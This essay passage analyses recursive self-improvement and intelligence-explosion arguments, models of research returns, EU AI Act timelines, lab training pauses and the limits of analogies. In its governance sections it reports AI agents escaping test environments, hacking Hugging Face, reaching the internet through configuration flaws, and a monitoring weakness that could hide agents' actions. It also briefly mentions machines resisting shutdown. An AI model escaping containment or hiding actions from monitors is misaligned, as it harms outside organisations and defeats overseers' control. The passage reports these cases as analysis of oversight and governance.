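Whether Engelbart's laboratory was an example of recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to its further improvement, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or computers from outside. Nearly every toolmaker has a feedback loop, but a company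 that has to keep hiring just to maintain its growth does not have self-sustaining acceleration.

### What a company can't change about itself

Yudkowsky (2013) answers the challenge most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues that people reinvested the large returns from farming, science and computers, but could never use them to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better basic ways of thinking. Companies have the same problem because they consist of people. An AI, however, could put its gains into more computers, faster ones, or better software for its own thinking.

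An AI could also find out much sooner whether a change had worked. A company that reorganises may wait years for the results, and it can't keep the old version of itself running for comparison. An AI could change one copy of itself, give both versions the same problems, and replace the old version everywhere if the new one did better.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much depends on the size of the returns, though he says he doesn't intend it as an argument by analogy. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough for Fermi to shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

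The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought the multiplication factor to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Because Fermi understood uranium, he could safely keep the reactor between the point where the reaction sustains itself and the point where prompt neutrons alone sustain it. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to control AI's self-improvement in the same way.

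He sketches three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Each further gain takes exponentially more work. Suppose 1,000 units of work produce a gain equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its original effort, it gets the logarithm of 1,006.908, or 6.915, so reinvesting achieves almost nothing.
- **Combustion.** AI progress resembles economic growth. It speeds up gradually as AIs do more of the world's work, and no single AI contributes more than a small part.
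- **Explosion.** An AI quickly reinvests its gains in its own thinking, for example by rewriting its software or getting access to more servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

His evidence for the third includes human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also depends on how much of human ability came from better brains rather than culture.

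Yudkowsky has identified a real difference between companies and AI, so the record of companies can't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. But an AI that can change its own mind wouldn't necessarily know which changes would improve it, just as a surgeon who could safely operate on her own brain still wouldn't know how to make herself cleverer.

### Does science show that such loops stay slow?

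The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science may be the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists produce knowledge and instruments that help other scientists produce more. Yet he thought physicists had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly. Improving one part of a system also exposes bottlenecks in other parts, so he expected self-improving systems to progress steadily rather than explode.

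He also argued that people build AI as a civilisation, using books, computers and the accumulated work of many generations. No human could design a greater intelligence alone, and he saw no reason to think that a single AI could.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks because people look for ways around them. Science may be slow partly because every child has to start again from nothing, which an AI wouldn't have to do. He also asked readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast but who still had to use ordinary computers. Waiting for experiments might reduce their speedup to fiftyfold, but they would still make a year's progress in about a week.

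Yudkowsky answered the argument about civilisation with the example of AlphaGo Zero. People had studied Go for many centuries, but this program surpassed them after playing against itself for three days, without using any human games. A single system can therefore sometimes outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation. Yudkowsky also thought that many of Chollet's arguments would wrongly imply that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their environment too.

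The growth of the economy refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, though 3% a year is too slow to call an explosion. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence against his claim, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and learn from every result. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in April 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes AI research as much messier, with researchers looking through data, developing intuitions and gambling on large experiments because of a hunch. Coding agents have advanced a great deal since he wrote, but they still have no simple measure of whether an idea will matter in two years.

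Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently made only steady progress. He blames human bureaucracies and would not expect a unified agent to have the same trouble. If he is right, the history of science is mainly evidence about institutions. But the problems may also have become harder, and an AI would have to deal with that too.

### The equation behind the disagreement

The disagreement largely comes down to one number. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses a common model of self-improvement, which we can write as

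dC/dt = kC^p

where C is the system's ability, dC/dt is how fast it is improving, k sets the initial speed, and p describes how much greater ability speeds up further progress, after allowing for the fact that problems get harder.

Doubling C multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p. If p is 1, progress becomes twice as fast, so ability keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If p is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, so the percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1.5, progress is 2.8 times as fast, so the percentage growth rate rises. The table starts with C = 1 and k = 0.5 a year.

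| Years | Ability when p = 0.5 | Ability when p = 1 | Ability when p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

After a year, the three systems' abilities are so close that a rough test would barely distinguish them. By the fourth year, one has quadrupled, another has grown about 7.4 times, and the third has grown without limit. In practice, something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to limit growth before ability became infinite.

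The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation helps to explain what p depends on. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Call the strength of this effect λ, so that doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ. Ideas also become harder to find as a field advances, by an amount β. Now suppose that AIs do all the research and learn to run twice as efficiently. The same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers, and

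p = 1 + λ − β

so the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8 and growth gradually slows down. This version measures only efficiency, and AIs might also find ways to think better.

An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. At most companies, innovations don't add to the research workforce. For example, a carmaker that finds a better way to weld doors can make more cars, but the discovery doesn't give it more engineers.

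*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a limit missing from the equation. Every loop takes some time, because someone has to design, train and test the next system. With human enhancement, each generation takes about twenty years. With AI it might take months, or much less for small changes. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined machines that worked on making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the faster machines would need one year for the second and six months for the third, and at that rate speed would become infinite after four years.

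Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five still take just under four years in total, but after that the speed doubles every month. It never becomes infinite, but it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

### How do the measured rates compare?

Output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2% a year since the Second World War. That growth reflects everything companies have learned about improving themselves, along with better machines and education. Some firms have improved far faster, but usually not for long.

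Research advances have come to require more effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this for several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad cites their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.5% a year. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years or so only because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. Similarly, in medicine, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

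AI training has become more efficient much faster than companies have become more productive. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls. A common estimate is a factor of 3 a year, and others range from 1.5 for small models to 10. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 in seven years, or around 2.5 a year.

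These rates don't measure the same thing, so the gap between 2% and 200% is misleading. AI companies have also increased their research effort enormously. Their staff grew two- or threefold a year in recent years, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate a return to research, which is

return to research = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

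with both as continuous rates. If efficiency and effort both triple each year, the return is 1. If efficiency triples while effort grows 2.5-fold, it is ln(3)/ln(2.5), or about 1.2. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold while effort grows 3.3-fold, it is about 0.8. The true figure is uncertain partly because companies don't publish what they spend on each kind of research.

Semiconductors do surprisingly well on this measure. Research effort grew eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, while transistor counts grew at a continuous rate of about 35%, for a return of about 5. So the return can be high even while research productivity falls. Chip research still didn't explode, because a better chip did little to help design the next one and companies had to keep hiring more engineers.

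Progress accelerates without outside help only if the whole loop is strong enough:

return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

Each effect is the percentage increase in one thing from a 1% increase in the other. The second factor was small for most of the history of chips. It also used to be close to zero for AI, because early language models did little to help the people who built them. The question is how large it has become.

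### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on AI engineers' reports about their own work, the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. If these effects compound, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly 4 times needed.

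The estimate suggests that the loop is real but still too weak to keep accelerating by itself. The estimate is also rising, so that could change soon. It relies on engineers' impressions, which are weak evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data and the model are very uncertain. METR, where two of them work, says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its staff went from writing all their own code to using agents that can write entire files. Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. AI has changed how the company works, but writing code is only one part of research.

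By Amdahl's law, the parts of AI research that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI reduced that to zero, research would be only about a third faster. Much faster progress may therefore come late, when AI takes over the last few slow steps.

The Decoder reports that METR has tested AI's research ability more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. Each 1% speed-up took them roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years for one person. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026, and they made only small contributions. That record was hard to improve on because people had already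 found the easy improvements.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents make only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. A robot that reaches only the low apples can greatly increase the harvest at first, but then adds little unless its reach grows.

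Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways an acceleration could stop early. AI might improve only part of the training process. If training has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments are another constraint because they need chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training of its products, so extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips.

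AI's self-improvement could also remain narrow. AI might become extraordinarily good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but improve much less at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. AI research would then speed up sharply without producing a superintelligence, which has to excel at nearly everything.

Measuring the loop more precisely would help, but it wouldn't tell us exactly how things will turn out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that high returns may later fall and low returns may rise. A measured figure above the threshold is therefore evidence that progress is accelerating now, but much weaker evidence of where the acceleration will end.

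### How much growth can we expect?

Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would make AI many times more intelligent than people within a short period. He gives five reasons:

- Such a claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Machines run into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms.
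- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He illustrates the danger of extending a trend with a famous 1960 paper, which found that world population was growing faster than exponentially and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed long before then, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

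Thorstad thinks ideas would get harder to find for AIs too, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers. This is a good reply to the claim that machines would escape diminishing returns. But it doesn't show that self-improvement must stall, since a growing number of AIs doing research could make up for harder problems. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses a parable about a factory owner who hires engineers to improve his methods. Its conclusion is suitably cautious. Each improvement may take more effort than the last, so self-improvement might level off rather than keep accelerating.

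His last objection relies on a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

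The choice of scale may explain part of this. Chess and Go players are usually compared by Elo rating, where an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly but its odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad could reply that the odds of winning at chess don't measure the ability to design a better AI. He does ask his opponents to find a measure that would, but there is no agreed one.

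The philosopher David Chalmers argues that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad is right that one example can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

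Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many factors of ten. He accepts that research can still take AI modestly beyond current knowledge before the difficulties add up. Even that may be enough to matter. If an AI company made ten years of ordinary progress in one year and then slowed down, it would fall short of the boldest predictions, but everyone else would still have had only a year to adapt.

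### The loop runs inside companies

The original challenge contrasted an AI that improves itself with an organisation that can't. In 2026 the two are hard to separate, because AI companies choose the research, buy the chips and decide which models to train. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicts that the effective workforces of the leading American AI companies will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Nearly all of those workers would be AIs, but they would still be working for a company.

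Some of the usual limits on organisations still apply. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If agents write a thousand changes a day and people can review only a hundred, the company has to leave the other nine hundred waiting, adopt them unread, or trust other AIs to check them. Writing code faster then gains the company nothing unless it relies less on human judgement.

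Computers are also scarce, and AI research competes with paying customers for them. Lambert noted that Meta had about 400,000 AI chips but used only 16,000 to train its Llama 3 model. He doubted that companies would soon let AIs spend billions of dollars' worth of computing on research the AIs chose themselves. A company might well do so if it expected a large enough return, but someone would first have to approve the budget.

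Companies also strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce a still better model. An AI alone on a server could rewrite its software, but it couldn't raise money to build a data centre. AI companies may therefore be the closest thing yet to Hanson's UberTool, except that they sell their tools along the way instead of keeping them secret.

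Yudkowsky's contrast would apply more cleanly if AI could do all the work of developing AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that could handle every stage, from choosing the research question to testing the finished model. Improvements to software alone might take such systems some way on the chips they already had, although sceptics often object that they would still need more hardware. A company could then own a cycle of AI improvement that none of its staff took part in. Until that happens, the fastest-improving systems are combinations of people, AIs and money, and their progress depends partly on how well the company is run.

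## Can governments and other institutions keep pace?

An AI company can change what it is training within a day, but a law that binds every AI company takes years because hundreds of people who disagree have to settle on its wording. The European Union's AI Act is a good example to measure because it covers most kinds of AI and its dates are public.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021.

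| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside products | 7.3 |

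A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many different tasks. A high-risk system is one that could seriously harm someone by making a mistake, such as wrongly rejecting a job or loan application.

When the Commission made its proposal, the best-known language model was GPT-3. OpenAI has since released three full generations (GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6), and Anthropic has released five generations of Claude. This count is crude because companies choose their version numbers and some of the largest improvements came between generations. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use. The rules for general-purpose models are the part of the Act most relevant to superintelligence, but the proposal had none. Legislators wrote most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

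WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's new powers allow it to demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But these powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A business association quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

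The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information, and nearly five months after the hack it had not announced a formal case.

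Some of the delay comes from regulators not knowing what happened. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had received incident reports from the companies but had no overall picture. She had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

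The EU can move faster on a narrow question. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, and by 2 December 2026 the amended Act banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps.

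The amending law also postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have begun in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the Council of the EU, says that legislators gave this part of the package the highest priority. They worked quickly partly to give officials more time to prepare the standards and guidelines that companies would have to follow, which the law firm Pinsent Masons gives as the reason for the delay.

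### How quickly a company can stop

OpenAI reacted to the July hack within weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on hold for longer. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and resumed on 1 October.

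Anthropic's delay is longer and was still in force in early December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down enough to steer safely. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was not a response to any incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its models better against theft.

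A chief executive can act this quickly because he needs few other people to agree, but that makes it easy for him to change his mind. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company released two updated models in November anyway. The commentary accepts that something was probably delayed, since Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. So outsiders can be fairly confident that the delay is real, but they can't check whether Anthropic uses it well.

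A bigger disagreement is over how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree on it. If he is right, six weeks at one company makes little difference by itself, and governments will have to negotiate a treaty, which is slow.

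Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. As AI development speeds up, a fixed wait lengthens each cycle by a larger percentage. If a new generation takes six months, waiting 14 days makes the cycle 8% longer, and waiting 90 days makes it 50% longer. If AI cut the work to one month, a 90-day wait would make the cycle four months long, and even if the work took no time, a company could complete only about four cycles a year. But the rule exempts safety research, and for now Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

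### Slow adoption as a brake

How slowly institutions change may itself limit AI's effects on the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, which take different amounts of time. They expect adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators have to change too. They count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

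Electricity shows how such a delay can arise. Many early factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which took decades. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model may similarly have to change who orders tests, who is responsible for errors and how it keeps records. Narayanan adds, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that we can't tell from tests of a model whether a product built on it is useful.

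One way to measure AI adoption is to count the firms that use it. If the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, it would take almost five more years at that pace to reach half of all firms. It may take less time, because new technologies often spread faster once they are familiar. But the count also includes firms that use AI only to write emails and have hardly begun to reorganise.

Aalborg University, which uses the essay in a course on AI policy, points out that Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't. A 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain why people share it, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

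### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

The opposite view is that slow institutions leave AI unchecked. Controls on markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries, as Danzig points out, and AI will allow much less time. For example, the South Sea Bubble ruined many British investors in 1720, but the United States did not create its Securities and Exchange Commission until 1934, after another great crash. Societies could learn this slowly because they survived each crash and the next one resembled it.

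The hack in July shows why slow adoption can't be the only safeguard. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be attacked by them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The activity happened at the stage Narayanan and Kapoor call invention, before there was a product to adopt. The AI Act has a similar gap, because it exempts some research. According to Bloomberg, the Commission might get around the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

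If models keep getting much better for several more years while employment, output and accidents change only gradually, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A disappointing new model would not support it, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote after some readers took GPT-5 as evidence for their view. Relying on slow adoption would be harder to justify if AI systems did more harm to organisations that had never used them, or if adoption became much faster. Faster adoption might happen if AI agents could rewrite a company's software and reorganise its work themselves.

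Both views can be right because they are about different places. An AI company can use a new model on its own code the same day and see within hours whether the code runs, usually without needing a regulator's permission. UNN reports that METR has found AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. But a hospital has to protect patients, train staff and satisfy insurers before it changes anything. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while most people notice little difference at work.

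Regulators learn mainly from products in use, so the further laboratories get ahead of adoption, the more regulators' experience comes from outdated systems. Slow adoption gives people time to adjust to changes in their jobs, but it offers much less protection against a laboratory accident. Slow change can also be harmful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy.

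### Could institutions use AI to speed themselves up?

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from the restricted environments in which it trains its models. The agents found software flaws that nobody had known about, along with mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its systems. Some of these let the agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training within 11 days. It is unclear how much time the agents saved, but they did a kind of work that a government inspector might also want done.

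Even when a company's own AIs can check quickly, outsiders still need to check too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when The Straits Times reported it.

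A government could use AI in similar ways, for example to compare a company's answers with its technical records. The AI Office, which has to read long replies from several companies, might benefit a great deal. But Amdahl's law applies to lawmaking too. Suppose drafting and analysis took up a third of the 63 months between the AI Act's proposal and the start of enforcement. Even if AI had eliminated that third, the process would still have taken three and a half years.

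Much of the remaining time goes to steps meant to let people take part. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban on sexual images and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. An AI could summarise the comments in minutes, but the people affected still need a few weeks to hear about the guidelines and form an opinion. A new law usually needs the approval of the European Parliament and of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, which must together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A court has to give an accused company time to prepare its defence, and voters can judge a government only after they have seen some of what it does. AI could help with the paperwork for all of these, but if it also made the decisions to save time, the public would lose its say in them.

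Governments can get around part of this problem by agreeing on a response in advance. After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges adopted rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. The exchanges and regulators took months to agree on the rules, but a halt now takes effect almost at once, without new debate. A compulsory waiting period for new AI models could work the same way. It would be harder to design, however, because a 7% fall in share prices is easy to see, but there is no agreed measure of when an AI has become too dangerous to keep training.

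## How do these analogies mislead?

There is no agreed measure of when an AI is too dangerous, so people who argue about rules for AI often compare it with things they already know how to govern. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust such comparisons. Their blog debate of late 2008, which began with Hanson's posts about UberTool, fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

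### Past cases or causes?

In a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson defended reasoning from past cases. We have to ignore most details of anything we think about, and which ones we should keep depends on the question. A hammer's length and conductivity matter if you want to know whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, but its colour and texture matter more if you want to hang it on the wall. A hammer and a mask may therefore be very similar as decorations but very different as tools. Hanson concluded that no feature is superficial in itself. An analogy is bad when we can learn too little about our question from the features it relies on.

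For machine intelligence, Hanson relied on features that economists use to explain growth. He counted about four sudden accelerations in growth: the arrival of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry. If the next one followed the same pattern, the transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. His argument from the past therefore allowed for large changes. He and Yudkowsky differed most over whether a single AI could go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

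Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that anyone who puts brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one group has nearly assumed the conclusion. In his view, past cases are a good guide only while their causes stay the same. Someone planning a new kitchen should ask how long other people's kitchens took, because similar delays will probably happen again. But the steady improvement of computer chips depended on engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times faster designed the chips, the old trend would no longer be much use for predicting progress. He expected faster progress in that case, but didn't claim to know how much faster.

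Yudkowsky's most extreme example is the first molecule that copied itself. An observer who had watched the universe until then would have seen nothing similar, and so could not have predicted squirrels by comparing the molecule with earlier events. Yudkowsky admitted that he might not have predicted them by thinking about causes either.

Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested the economists' concepts over decades, while Yudkowsky had mostly worked out his own. One reader added that Yudkowsky's favourite concept, the "optimization process", is just as broad as Hanson's group of transitions. The complaint is fair, since the concept covers both natural selection and human thought.

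Both methods have failed badly. The 1960 calculation that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 extended a trend beyond the conditions that had produced it. In 1798, Thomas Malthus reasoned from causes, arguing that population tends to grow until food runs short, which keeps most people poor. His argument fitted most of history up to his time, but incomes in industrial countries then rose for two centuries.

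Engineers landed on the Moon without an earlier landing to learn from. But as Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* acknowledges, even they assumed that each screw would behave as it had before. They used past cases for the parts and calculation for the whole. Nobody can do this for a superintelligence yet, because nobody knows what all the parts would be. Economists can add AI workers to their models, as in the version of Jones's model where AIs do all the research, but they have no past economy to test the result against. A past case is still useful if we can say what caused the outcome and why the same cause would operate in a machine.

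### Common mistakes

Many bad comparisons make one of a few mistakes, several of which have names in Arbital's entry on corporations. One is the "noncentral fallacy", which means putting something in a category where it barely belongs and then treating it as a typical member. Boeing is superintelligent in the loose sense that it can design an airliner and no individual can. People who call Boeing a superintelligence may then expect other superintelligences to share traits that Boeing has because it is a company, such as being slow, cautious and full of committees.

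Another mistake is to choose whichever group of past cases gives the answer you want. Suppose two people are arguing about how soon AI will change most people's working lives. One compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories. The other compares it with the smartphone, which most American adults owned within ten years of the first iPhone. Arbital calls this "reference class tennis" because they could go on like this indefinitely. To make progress, they would have to ask whether adopting AI is more like rearranging a factory or buying a phone.

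People also infer that something is safe because they have survived a milder version of it. A town with a two-metre flood wall may have got through a hundred one-metre floods, but that is almost no evidence about how it would fare in a three-metre flood. Arguing that a far more capable system would be safe because we have survived markets for centuries makes the same mistake. Milder cases are informative when whatever protected us would also work against the stronger version, so we need to know what that protection was.

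Sometimes a comparison merely changes the subject. Saying "companies are the real danger" doesn't answer whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, because both could be. Arbital calls this reply derailing unless the speaker has already argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently unlikely. The reply would be relevant to deciding how to divide a limited budget between the two problems, but then the speaker would need to compare how likely and how serious they are. It is equally unhelpful to answer a complaint about a company's pollution by saying that AI is the real danger.

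Finally, people read human motives into machines. A machine might resist being switched off only because it couldn't finish its task while it was off. If we assumed that it was afraid of dying, we might try to reassure it when we needed to change the task. The opposite mistake is to assume that a machine without fear would never resist. Language models may imitate human motives because they learn from human writing. Researchers can test whether a particular model does this, but they can't find out by imagining how they would feel in its place. People make a similar mistake about abilities when they give a machine an IQ, which treats its abilities as if they were a human's.

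### What each comparison leaves out

The table compares the five familiar things with a superintelligence that runs on computers. The company column largely follows Arbital's list of differences. The last column describes what seems plausible, because nobody has built such a system.

| Property | Enhanced human | Rich person | Ant colony or bee swarm | Company | Market | Digital superintelligence |
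|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thought than ordinary people | Perhaps slightly | No | No | No | No | Likely |
| Exact copying | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unified aims | Mostly | The owner, but not the staff | Mostly | Partly | No | Possibly |
| Dependence on human cooperation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | At first |
| Rivals of equal strength | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
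| Ability to redesign itself | Barely | Barely | No | Its structure, but not its staff's brains | Its rules, but not its traders' brains | Possibly |

None of the five can copy itself exactly, so the analogies help least in understanding copying, which may be one of a digital mind's greatest advantages.

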